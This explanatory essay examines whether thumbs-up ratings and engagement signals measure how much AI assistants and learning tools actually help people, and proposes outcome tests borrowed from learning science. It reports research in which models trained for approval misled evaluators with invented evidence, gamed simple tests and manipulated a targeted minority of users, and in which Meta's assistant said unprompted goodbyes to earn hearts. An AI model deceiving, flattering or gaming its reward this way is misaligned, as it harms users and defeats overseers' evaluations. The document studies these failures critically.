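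Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for speed, much as students at Harvard mistook an easy lecture for a good one. They may also have been happy to trade a little time for easier work, in which case liking the tool was perfectly reasonable. (Unlike Shen and Tamkin's trial, this one didn't test what anyone had learned.)

The slowdown finding is out of date for current tools. In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole programming task.

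| Trial and participants | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. The programmers' enthusiasm for the tools made their effect harder to measure. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some participants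 ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the *value* of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups. AI very likely does speed up many programmers now, but we can't tell by how much from a survey or from a trial that people avoid.

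### Convincing answers and correct ones

The studies discussed so far compare assistants that were not trained to earn the ratings in question. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models that were trained for approval. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference-based training.) They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgments. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

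Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often after training. In one version of the experiment, on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of the earlier answers and 65% of the later ones. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

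Later work has seriously weakened these findings. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found bugs that, in their view, prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, so that persuasion was the only way to earn more reward. For instance, about 35% of the programming prompts were cut off before the end.

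Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups, in which the reward came from general human preferences about chatbot answers. With a newer base model and a few small fixes, the model stopped gaming the reward but still learned little. After they also fixed the main bugs, training appeared to make its answers far more accurate. They didn't rerun the other two setups, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

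The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference-based training makes models more misleading. If anything, approval and accuracy improved together in the corrected version. The bugs matter less for the simpler finding that evaluators with three minutes accepted over 40% of those wrong answers even before the training. Ordinary users are often in a hurry too, and unlike the evaluators, they don't get a bonus for spotting mistakes.

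### Harm to a small minority of users

An average can also hide who is harmed. Williams and colleagues found this with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. The model could identify these users because each conversation included background about the user, which for the 2% implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Other users responded badly to harmful encouragement, so training reinforced it only where those clues appeared.

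Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 200 reward harmful advice. The figures here are invented.

| | Other 9,800 users | 200 users who reward harmful advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate before training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Thumbs-up rate after training | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |
| Change in well-being | None | −1 SD | −0.02 SD |

The approval rate rises slightly, and the average loss of well-being is too small for most trials to detect. If the update also made the other 9,800 users just 0.05 SD better off, average well-being would rise by about 0.03 SD. Reading individual conversations isn't a reliable check either, because someone who read 50 conversations from randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the 200.

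Williams and colleagues also found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved these scores, but the models remained nearly as harmful to the users they targeted. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

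Those users were simulated, and the experiments with people haven't found a vulnerable group of this kind. In Ibrahim's three-week study, the main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Conlon and Schwardmann found that frequent AI users moderated their views more than other people did after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that effects were similar across demographic groups and personalities. They concluded in their 2025 preprint that "anyone" can be susceptible, but softened this to "almost anyone" in the journal version.

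These traits are broad, however, and the people most at risk may share something rarer, such as an addiction or the beginnings of a delusion. If two percent of the 800 people in Cheng's live chats were at risk in this way, only about eight would have talked to each chatbot. Even a severe effect on so few people would be hard to detect, especially if the researchers didn't know which people to look at.

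## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares twelve of the cases so far. "Together" means that the version, class or professor that did better on the signal also led to a better outcome, and "apart" means that it led to a worse one.

| Case | Signal | Who gave it, and when | Outcome measured | Signal and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics classes | Feeling of learning | Students, at the end of class | Test minutes later | Apart |
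| Medical school sessions | Feeling of learning | Students, at the end of class | Test minutes later | Together |
| Air Force calculus | Ratings of professors | Students, during the course | Grades in calculus and later courses | Together in calculus, apart later |
| Khan Academy with supervisors, India | Minutes of practice | Students' activity, all year | Independent mathematics test | Together |
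| GPT Base in Turkey | Practice score | Students' work, just before the exam | Exam without AI | Apart |
| Chatbots on quarrels | Rating of the answers | Participants, right after the chat | Willingness to repair the relationship | Apart |
| Chatbots on tax, savings and similar decisions | Rating of usefulness | Participants, after using the chatbot | Size of errors | Together, by small amounts |
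| METR's first trial | Estimated time saved | Programmers, after the tasks | Recorded working time | Apart |
| Duolingo's A/B tests | Weighted minutes, return visits | Learners' activity, within days | None published | Never compared |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs up or down | Users, right after an answer | None reported | Never compared |
| Meta's assistant | Hearts | Users, often as they left | None for users' benefit | Never compared |
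| Meta's AI characters | Active days, messages | Users' activity, over a week | None for users' benefit | Never compared |

In the last four rows, companies changed their products to raise the signal, and none of them has published a comparison of that signal with what users gained. In most of the other rows, researchers compared two fixed versions that nobody had tuned to earn good ratings. We therefore know most about these signals in the cases where there was the least pressure to raise them. One exception is a small experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained models to earn approval. After other researchers fixed bugs in the experiment, approval and accuracy seemed to improve together.

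Counting the rows wouldn't show how often signals mislead, because surprising results attract more attention. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 A/B testing experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts thought that, for this reason, published work exaggerates how often a short-term gain becomes a long-term loss.

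### Four causes of divergence

Users often give feedback before they know the outcome. Air Force students rated their calculus professors before taking the follow-on courses, and the simulated users in Williams's experiments rated a booking before they could learn that it had failed. Measuring for longer can reverse the result. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that switched off some of the ranking rules against clickbait and other poor content. After a month, the affected users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

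Waiting also makes the signal harder to use. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, presumably because so much else happens to the user in the meantime. And waiting helps only if users eventually find out that they were misled, which may never happen to someone whose chatbot wrongly told him he was in the right.

People can also take effort as a sign that they aren't learning. Harvard students felt they had learned less in the classes that taught them more, and undergraduates rated their learning lower when they did the mixed homework that raised their test scores. The 146 medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* did not make this mistake. After active sessions, they scored 0.27 SD higher and rated their learning 0.56 SD higher. They discussed each question for only a minute or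 two before the instructor explained the answer, so they may have had little time to feel stuck. They had also worked in teams the year before. But the stronger half of the class felt they had learned 0.48 SD more and scored only 0.05 SD higher, a score difference that could easily be due to chance.

The people who respond may not be typical. Few students used Khan Academy as much as it recommends, and users left hearts on few of the messages from Meta's assistant, which they had to press and hold to do. Hearts were also concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they tell us little about what makes a good answer to a tax question.

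Differences between people can mislead a company even when it records everyone's behavior. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. Suppose the service makes a change, and 900 of its 1,000 subscribers, who would stay whatever happens, watch an extra hour a week. The other 100, who were already thinking of leaving, watch half an hour less and cancel more often. Average viewing rises by 0.85 hours a week while the service loses subscribers.

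Finally, people and models find easy ways to raise a score. Duolingo learners repeated the easiest lessons for points, and Meta's assistant said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Product teams can do this too. One expert in the workshop described a team that finds in past experiments that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer tell the team much about activity on day 60.

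The right fix depends on the cause. Asking for the rating a week later would help with the failed booking, and asking a random sample of users would help with the hearts. Neither would stop learners from repeating easy lessons.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

Suppose that a user's rating of an answer, R, is the sum of how much it helps her, Q, and how pleasant it is, P:

R = Q + P

Suppose also that Q and P vary independently across the assistant's current answers, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between the rating and the help is then

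1 / √(1 + 1) = 0.71

This is higher than even Feldman's estimate of 0.57 for student ratings, and most companies would be happy with it. But if an update makes every answer more pleasant by 1 and less helpful by 0.3, ratings rise by 0.7, so the company releases the update and its users are worse off.

The correlation was accurate, but it described answers in which pleasantness and helpfulness were unrelated. If the company only picks from those answers, ratings are a good guide to helpfulness. When Q and P follow bell curves, an answer rated two points above average is, on average, one point more helpful. The correlation can't predict the effect of an update that makes answers more pleasant but less helpful, because the earlier answers had no such tradeoff. Other updates raise both. For example, when Meta's characters stopped answering Hindi speakers in English, their replies probably became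 more helpful and more pleasant.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a general version of this model, in which a measure equals the true goal plus an independent error. They show that even picking from existing options can go wrong if the choice is very selective. When the errors follow a bell curve, the measure loses its value only very slowly. But if a few errors are enormous, the top-rated options are mostly those with enormous errors, and choosing them can do harm. For such errors, they suggest as a rough limit that nobody should select a smaller share of the options than

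√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting harder keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, but as extreme errors become more common, it stops helping and then does harm. Neither Meta team reports how common extreme errors are in its reward models, though the failure of version 12 is what we would expect if they had some.

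### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For the law to apply, a measure must have been informative and someone must then have tried to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways in which this can happen, first listed by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

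- *Regressional.* The measure was never perfect. A team that picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who aren't very good.
- *Extremal.* The target lies outside the range in which the pattern held. Russian pupils gained from 45 minutes of mathematics software a week, but no more from 90.
- *Causal.* The measure and the goal had a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. A model that learns to write longer answers doesn't thereby make them informative.
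- *Adversarial.* Someone manipulates the measure, as the Duolingo users who cheated did.

The law describes only a tendency. It doesn't specify how much pressure is too much, or whether the outcome will get worse or just stop improving. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking more exactly. The proxy must correlate with the true goal while the system behaves as it did before training, and training on the proxy must then make results on the true goal worse than they were before. One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. After the self-driving cars were trained to maximize average speed, that correlation broke down and total commuting time was longer than before training.

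By this standard, we can't tell whether the assistant Meta trained on heart reactions was reward hacking, because nobody measured whether its users were better or worse off overall.

### Prentice's condition

Medical researchers often want to replace an outcome that takes years to observe, such as death, with one they can measure sooner. They call the replacement a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, argued that it deserves the name only if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. He turned this into two requirements. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction:

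chance of outcome, given surrogate and treatment = chance of outcome, given surrogate

The second requirement rules out any effect of the treatment that does not act through the surrogate. Practice scores in the Turkish trial almost certainly fail it. A student who solved 80% of the practice problems with a textbook had probably learned more than one who solved 80% with GPT Base. The chatbot affected learning by doing some of the work, and the practice score didn't reflect that.

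A surrogate can also be valid for one comparison and not for another. Prentice notes that blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, thumbs-up ratings might be a fair way to compare two assistants that differ in how often their code runs, but they would be a poor way to compare two that differ in how much they flatter the user.

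Two medical examples show what can happen when a surrogate only correlates with the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac deaths. The drug won approval, but later trials found that it increased those deaths. In breast cancer, patients whose tumors disappear after drug treatment before surgery have less than half the risk of a later relapse or death. Yet *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that across 12 trials, a treatment's effect on how often tumors disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

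Prentice's condition is so strict that, according to Buyse and colleagues, it hasn't led to convincing claims that any surrogate is valid. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions that are easier to apply, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes:

1. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
2. Might the surrogate and the outcome be associated only because something else affects both?
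3. Might the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those in whom a better surrogate leads to a better outcome?

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the surrogate is less likely to mislead. That answer seems reasonable for supervised practice on Khan Academy. For an AI update that raises thumbs-up ratings, the answer to the first question depends on how the update raises them. If it makes the assistant agree with users' mistakes, the answer is yes. An expert has to judge whether it does, because no one can tell from the ratings alone.

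### How assistants differ from educational software

Most requests to an assistant aren't attempts to learn. In 2025, about 10% of messages to ChatGPT asked for tutoring or teaching. That is a huge number of messages, but for most of the rest, testing what the user can do alone a week later would be pointless.

Assistants also have no syllabus. The Air Force Academy could compare professors because every student took the same calculus exam. An assistant may explain a tax form, plan a birthday party and discuss a divorce within an hour, and no single test covers all three. People may also disagree about what a good outcome of the divorce conversation would be. These differences make an assistant's benefit to users harder to measure, but they don't make ratings a better substitute.

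A language app works only if people return to it, while an assistant often does its job best by answering once. Engagement is therefore usually harder to interpret for an assistant than for a course, unless people use the assistant for company or long-term study.

Model training also searches harder for high scores than a designer does. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, but each experiment tests a change that somebody thought of and can describe. Han and colleagues updated their model about 10,000 times, on 128 examples each time, and it learned the early goodbyes without anyone proposing them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that strong training pushes a model toward the unusual answers that a reward model scores least reliably.

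The amount of feedback limits how far such a search can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the true improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model, and K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far training may move the new model from the old one. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further brings no more improvement and may make the answers worse. Extra data raises this limit slowly, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best possible improvement by only about 40%.

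The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. A large model stood in for human judges and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, which were either accurate or randomly noisy. Hearts, however, are consistently biased toward farewells, so collecting more of them would teach a reward model that bias more precisely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the old model can guarantee some improvement on the true goal, and that the penalty needs to be larger when the proxy is more weakly correlated with the goal. Their theory and experiments favor a penalty that, unlike the usual KL penalty, also depends on the situations the system's actions lead to. But to set the size of the penalty this way, a company has to know the correlation, which requires measuring the goal at least once.

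### The case against the comparison

A skeptic could argue that classroom results have little bearing on AI assistants, because learning is unusual in that the work that helps students learn often feels bad. Someone who asks for a recipe, a spreadsheet formula or a bug fix likes the answer if it works, and usually finds out within minutes.

The skeptic could also point to evidence from online companies. In the workshop, most experts said that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find one experiment in which a clear effect had later become a clear effect in the opposite direction. Against this record, a few results from physics and calculus courses look like a weak reason to distrust ratings,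 especially as some of the effects were only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. An assistant that behaved like a strict tutor would also annoy the many people who just want an answer.

This argument is right about many requests. If people rate code after running it, for example, a thumbs up is good evidence that the code ran, and classroom experiments don't weaken that evidence.

The evidence from online companies offers limited reassurance because it compares short-term business results with long-term ones. Netflix's tests can show that two weeks of data predict two months of data, but not that viewers are better off. The workshop's experts also named changes to content quality as one of the main cases where effects reverse, along with pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from games. Content quality is the closest equivalent to the quality of an assistant's answers. When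 Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into refining their searches for the same task, and only gradually came back less often. An assistant whose answers got worse might also receive more messages at first. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so their long experiments aren't a representative sample.

Signals can also diverge from outcomes when nobody is trying to learn. The people who discussed their quarrels with a chatbot weren't studying anything, and METR's programmers were working on projects they knew well. Of the four causes, only mistaking effort for failure has much to do with learning in particular, and the programmers may have made a similar mistake by taking easier work for faster work.

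The skeptic has a stronger case about the numbers. We can't use the correlation of −0.31 between professors' ratings and later grades to estimate how thumbs-up ratings relate to good tax advice, and that relationship could well be strongly positive. The relationship probably varies with how soon users can check the answer. They can run code before they rate it, but they usually have to rate advice about a medical symptom, a quarrel or a business plan before they know how it turned out.

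## Outcome tests that could be borrowed from learning science

A company can check later what happened after users got medical or business advice, much as researchers at the Air Force Academy looked up students' later grades. It doesn't have to rely on what users think of the advice on the day they get it. Education researchers have several kinds of test for this purpose, and each guards against a different mistake and has its own drawbacks.

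### Tests without the tool

An unassisted test guards against crediting users with work that the assistant did. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), researchers turned off access to GPT for both groups during a 20-minute exam. Researchers can do this easily on a platform they control, but people at home can open another chatbot, and supervising them costs money.

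*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) shows how much assisted and unassisted results can differ. Over four weeks, people tried to spot misinformation before, during and after getting help from an AI. Their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the AI's help than before it. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, they did 15.3 points worse in week 4 than at the start. A company that measured only the assisted judgments would have missed this decline. Some of the decline may be due to boredom with the task rather than the AI.

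### Tests after a delay

A delayed test can reveal gains that fade, or losses that appear only later. The right delay depends on how long the person needs the knowledge. It is hard to predict which effects will last. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in four countries that still had an effect two weeks later, and fact-checks about COVID-19 whose effect disappeared within weeks.

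The main cost is that people don't come back. The researchers behind *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 chatbot users, and only 439 answered again about a year later. Uneven losses are worse. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), 20% of the people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic were missing after two months, against 8% of those who had read a textbook. Suppose 70% of the people who returned in each group now reject a myth. If everyone missing from the chat group still believes it and everyone missing from the textbook group rejects it, the true shares are

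chat group: 0.80 × 70% = 56%

textbook group: 0.92 × 70% + 8% = 72%

so two groups that look equal could differ by 16 points. That is an extreme case, and in this experiment the people who dropped out had started with beliefs about as strong as everyone else's.

Testing people right away can also distort the results of a later test, because answering questions helps people remember the answers. Researchers can avoid this by giving some participants only the later test.

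### Tests on new problems

A transfer task guards against mistaking memorized answers for understanding. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) tested people on a topic after an eight-day study. The test used multiple-choice questions from online courses to measure recall and understanding. It then asked people to apply and evaluate ideas, and finally to create a three-day meal plan.

A meal plan takes longer to mark than a multiple-choice question, and two markers may disagree about it. Researchers also have to decide how different the new problem should be. If only the numbers in an equation change, the algebra student may pass by repeating the steps she memorized. If the test is about calculus, she may fail even though she learned the algebra well.

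### Questions kept out of training

Duolingo kept its checkpoint questions out of its lessons, so learners couldn't memorize them. Developers of an AI assistant also have to keep the questions out of the model's training. Otherwise the assistant may drill users on exactly what is on the test, and their scores will rise more than their general skill.

Developers can also overuse a test by choosing between versions with it. Suppose 20 versions of an assistant teach equally well, and each version's measured effect has a standard error of 0.05 SD. The highest of 20 such results will, on average, be about 1.87 standard errors too high:

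1.87 × 0.05 = 0.09 SD

That is close to the median effect in Kraft's collection of school trials, but here it is due entirely to chance. A second test with new questions and new users would show that the winner is no better than the rest. However, someone has to keep writing new questions and checking that they are as hard as the old ones.

### Predicted and actual scores

Before a test, researchers can ask people how many questions they expect to get right. Suppose users of one assistant predict 8 out of 10 and score 5, while users of another predict 6 and score 6. The first group overestimates its score by 3 points. If it also gives its assistant better ratings, that overconfidence may explain why.

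The question takes seconds to answer, but the answer is useful only if people then take the test. Researchers also need to compare groups, because METR's programmers judged fairly well which tasks would take longest but misjudged the effect of AI.

Predictions can also show whether users know what they are giving up. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either a coding agent, which edited their code directly, or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Students with the agent understood their code less well and said so, but still preferred the agent, so they were at least partly aware of the trade-off. Students in the Turkish trial who didn't notice that they had learned less could not take that loss into account.

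### Who writes the test

Developers who write their own tests tend to get larger effects. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programs. Effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. A company that announces a gain of 0.30 SD from a small trial with its own test should therefore expect less from a large trial with someone else's. (These are averages, so halving any particular result would be only a rough guess.)

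Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) also found larger effects on developers' tests than on independent ones in data from the What Works Clearinghouse, even after accounting for study quality and program type. They concluded that the two kinds of test overlap little in what they measure. This may be because a developer's test contains more questions close to what the program taught. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* partly supports this explanation. It found larger effects on tests where the benefit varied a lot from question to question. Accounting for this variation, and for how the benefit related to question difficulty, reduced the gap between the two kinds of test from 0.24 to 0.15 SD.

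Independent tests have a weakness too. A broad state mathematics exam may include only two questions on linear equations, so it could miss a real improvement in students' ability to solve them. A sensible compromise is to have an outsider write a narrow test of that skill. For most requests to an assistant, though, no ready-made test exists.

### From a score to a claim

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. He described two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, such as the difficulty of the English in a mathematics test.

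Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, later proposed setting out the whole argument from score to decision and checking each step. Suppose users of a new assistant do better on a ten-question tax quiz a week later, and the company concludes that it should release the new version. It is relying on four steps:

1. *Scoring:* the markers counted the right answers as right.
2. *Generalization:* users would also do better on ten other questions of the same kind.
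3. *Extrapolation:* people who do better on such questions make fewer mistakes on their own tax forms.
4. *Decision:* the improvement is worth any cost, such as longer conversations.

Each step needs its own evidence. For example, comparing quiz scores with errors on real forms could support the third step, but better marking can't.

### The American Psychological Association's report

The American Psychological Association published its *Expert Report on Children's and Adolescents' Learning with Educational Technology* on September 3, 2026. A panel of psychologists, learning scientists and educational technology experts reviewed research and made ten recommendations. *Students' Tech Engagement Doesn't Equal Learning, Psychologists Warn* (Langreo, 2026) quotes the report as saying that "the real test of learning happens after the app is closed." The report advises schools to judge apps by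 learning goals instead of engagement or enjoyment, and to ask what the technology replaces.

*A new APA report on technology in education* (De Bruyckere, 2026) explains that the APA's definition of learning requires that students can later remember, understand and apply what they did in a tool. The APA report therefore supports using unassisted, delayed and transfer tests together. It also recommends letting students try something themselves before AI gives them a first answer or draft.

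Chalkbeat's *American Psychological Association calls for higher ed tech standards, not screen bans* says that schools should ask for independent evaluations instead of vendor-commissioned studies, and look at which students benefit as well as the average. The APA puts most of the responsibility on the companies that make the products and the institutions that adopt them, according to TherapyToronto's *With education technology, engagement is not the same as learning*, which reproduces the press release.

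Chalkbeat also says the report finds that widespread gamification harms learning, but the finding the article lists is only that features meant to hold attention *can* distract from learning. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since children in Peru who got streak messages did better on a mathematics test than those who got none.

The report covers ages 5 to 18 and products that promise learning. Nicole Barnes, the APA's lead psychologist for education, told Langreo that schools shouldn't treat every technology they use as a learning tool. An adult who asks ChatGPT about a parking fine isn't using it as a learning tool, so the outcome test has to depend on the request.

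### Checks for different requests

When someone asks for help *learning* a skill, the natural test is whether they can solve new problems without help some weeks later. Researchers have run such tests in trials, though often only minutes or days after practice.

For a coding task, a company can count defects in the finished program and test whether the user can change it. Balepur and colleagues did both. They scored each game against a list of rules, which they hid so that students couldn't write code just to satisfy it. They then asked 12 questions about the student's own code and gave everyone 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent.

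Students who had used the agent built better games at first but did much worse on the questions. They did only slightly better at adding features, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent had improved the first version. Fixing everyone's code before the second task might make the test cleaner, since nobody would struggle because of old bugs.

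Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a test that is easier to mark. Their 35 participants wrote one short program with a chatbot and another without, unaware that a test would follow. The researchers then planted errors in the code. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written without the chatbot, and finished 20% faster. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used just four multiple-choice questions about each piece of code, which a company could do even more cheaply.

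Checking that a program runs can't replace these tests. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helped people finish tasks faster and more correctly but didn't improve their understanding of the code. Current coding agents are far stronger than the models Balepur's and Oertel's teams used, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, so people now have less need to fix the code by hand.

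For a *factual* question, a company can ask what the user believes a week later. Chatbots built to correct false beliefs have done well on similar checks. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people's belief in their most deeply held financial misconception fell by about 30 points more than their belief in neutral statements, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the change was still detectable ten days later. This is consistent with the misinformation study, in which people got worse at judging new items on their own. Someone can remember a correction without getting better at spotting the next false claim. A person who asks one factual question may need only the correction.

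The check should measure whether the belief is true, and not whether the user still agrees with the assistant, which may have been wrong. It can also take account of confidence by asking how likely the user thinks a claim is and computing

penalty = (stated probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A user who is 90% sure of a false claim gets a penalty of 0.81, while one who is 60% sure gets 0.36. An assistant that makes people more confident in their mistakes would therefore score worse, even if they made no more of them.

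Outcomes are hardest to measure for personal advice. A company can ask whether the person followed the advice and what happened next. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but this doesn't show that they benefited. Someone who asked about a quarrel may also report that all is well when the other person disagrees, and many people won't want a company to ask about private matters such as a divorce.

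Follow-ups on well-being are further along. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some people chatted with the companion app Replika while others played word games, and the researchers surveyed them again four weeks after the final interview. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial meant to show whether a well-being chatbot raised college students' well-being or protected them from a decline. Without a comparison group, a chatbot that kept students' well-being steady through a difficult term would appear to have had no effect.

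| Request | What researchers have tried | Proposed for everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a skill | Unassisted tests, mostly soon after practice | New problems several weeks later |
| Coding | Hidden rules, planted errors and changes to the code, soon after the task | Counting later defects and asking for a change a month later |
| Factual question | Checking beliefs days or months after a correction | Checking beliefs a week after ordinary questions |
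| Personal advice | Asking about intentions, actions and well-being | Asking how things turned out, including the other person's view where both agree |

### How OpenAI and Google measure learning

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI gave some of them study mode, a version of ChatGPT with instructions to guide students through the work. The others used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. In an analysis that kept all students in their assigned groups, those given study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but neuroscience scores showed no clear difference. Technical problems had cut into some students' neuroscience study time.

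The trial didn't compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's guidance helps or whether any chatbot would have done as well. The students also took each exam without a long delay after their study sessions, and OpenAI says the real test is whether the gains last.

OpenAI developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research group at Stanford. Its automatic graders find "learning moments" in students' conversations, score them and track each student over time. The suite also gives students other organizations' tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory, and it can include their school exam results. Researchers are studying it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

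The outside tests and exam results are the strongest part of this plan. A grader that rewards persistence in a chat measures behavior inside the tool, so its scores are a proxy for learning until someone shows that they predict what students can do elsewhere. OpenAI also wants to use the outcomes to improve its models, which is a good reason to measure them. But if it trains models on the graders' scores, it will need other tests to find out whether students learned more. This fall, OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* called research on whether AI helps learning "early and mixed."

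*An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) reports Google's own comparison of its Learn Your Way app with a textbook. Students took one recall test right after studying and another later. Time spent studying didn't predict scores on either test, whichever tool students used. The later test was worth only six points, so a single question could greatly change a student's score.

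### What the tests leave out

Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing quickly may be enough for some projects, such as a personal website made for fun. One of their participants asked why anyone should learn all this when the AI can build it. A company that judged its coding agent only by users' understanding might make it withhold code from people who don't want to learn.

Someone who can't change her own program without the assistant has less autonomy in one sense, but she may have freely chosen to spend her time on something else. One measure in OpenAI's suite tracks whether learners shape their own studies or let the model direct them. That is useful for a course, but it won't show whether someone who delegated a chore wanted to.

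Enjoyment also matters in its own right. If someone asks for a bedtime story, the outcome is mostly whether the child liked it. De Bruyckere praises the APA report for also considering sleep, relationships and privacy, which a test of learning would miss even when the student wants to learn.

A company could ask a small share of users at the start whether they want to learn or just get a task done, and choose the outcome test accordingly. Some will change their minds, such as a programmer who wanted only working code but then has to fix it when it breaks. Asking again at the follow-up would show how many users now wish they had understood more.

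## Designing a trial of an assistant trained on user feedback

A company that has trained its assistant on thumbs-up ratings will want to know whether the new model helps people more than the old one. Suppose it recruits people who want to learn to fill in their own tax returns. They use the assistant for four weeks, and three weeks later they take a quiz without it. An ordinary A/B test already assigns users to models at random, so the company mainly has to run the test longer, add the quiz and get people to take it.

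### Assigning people for weeks

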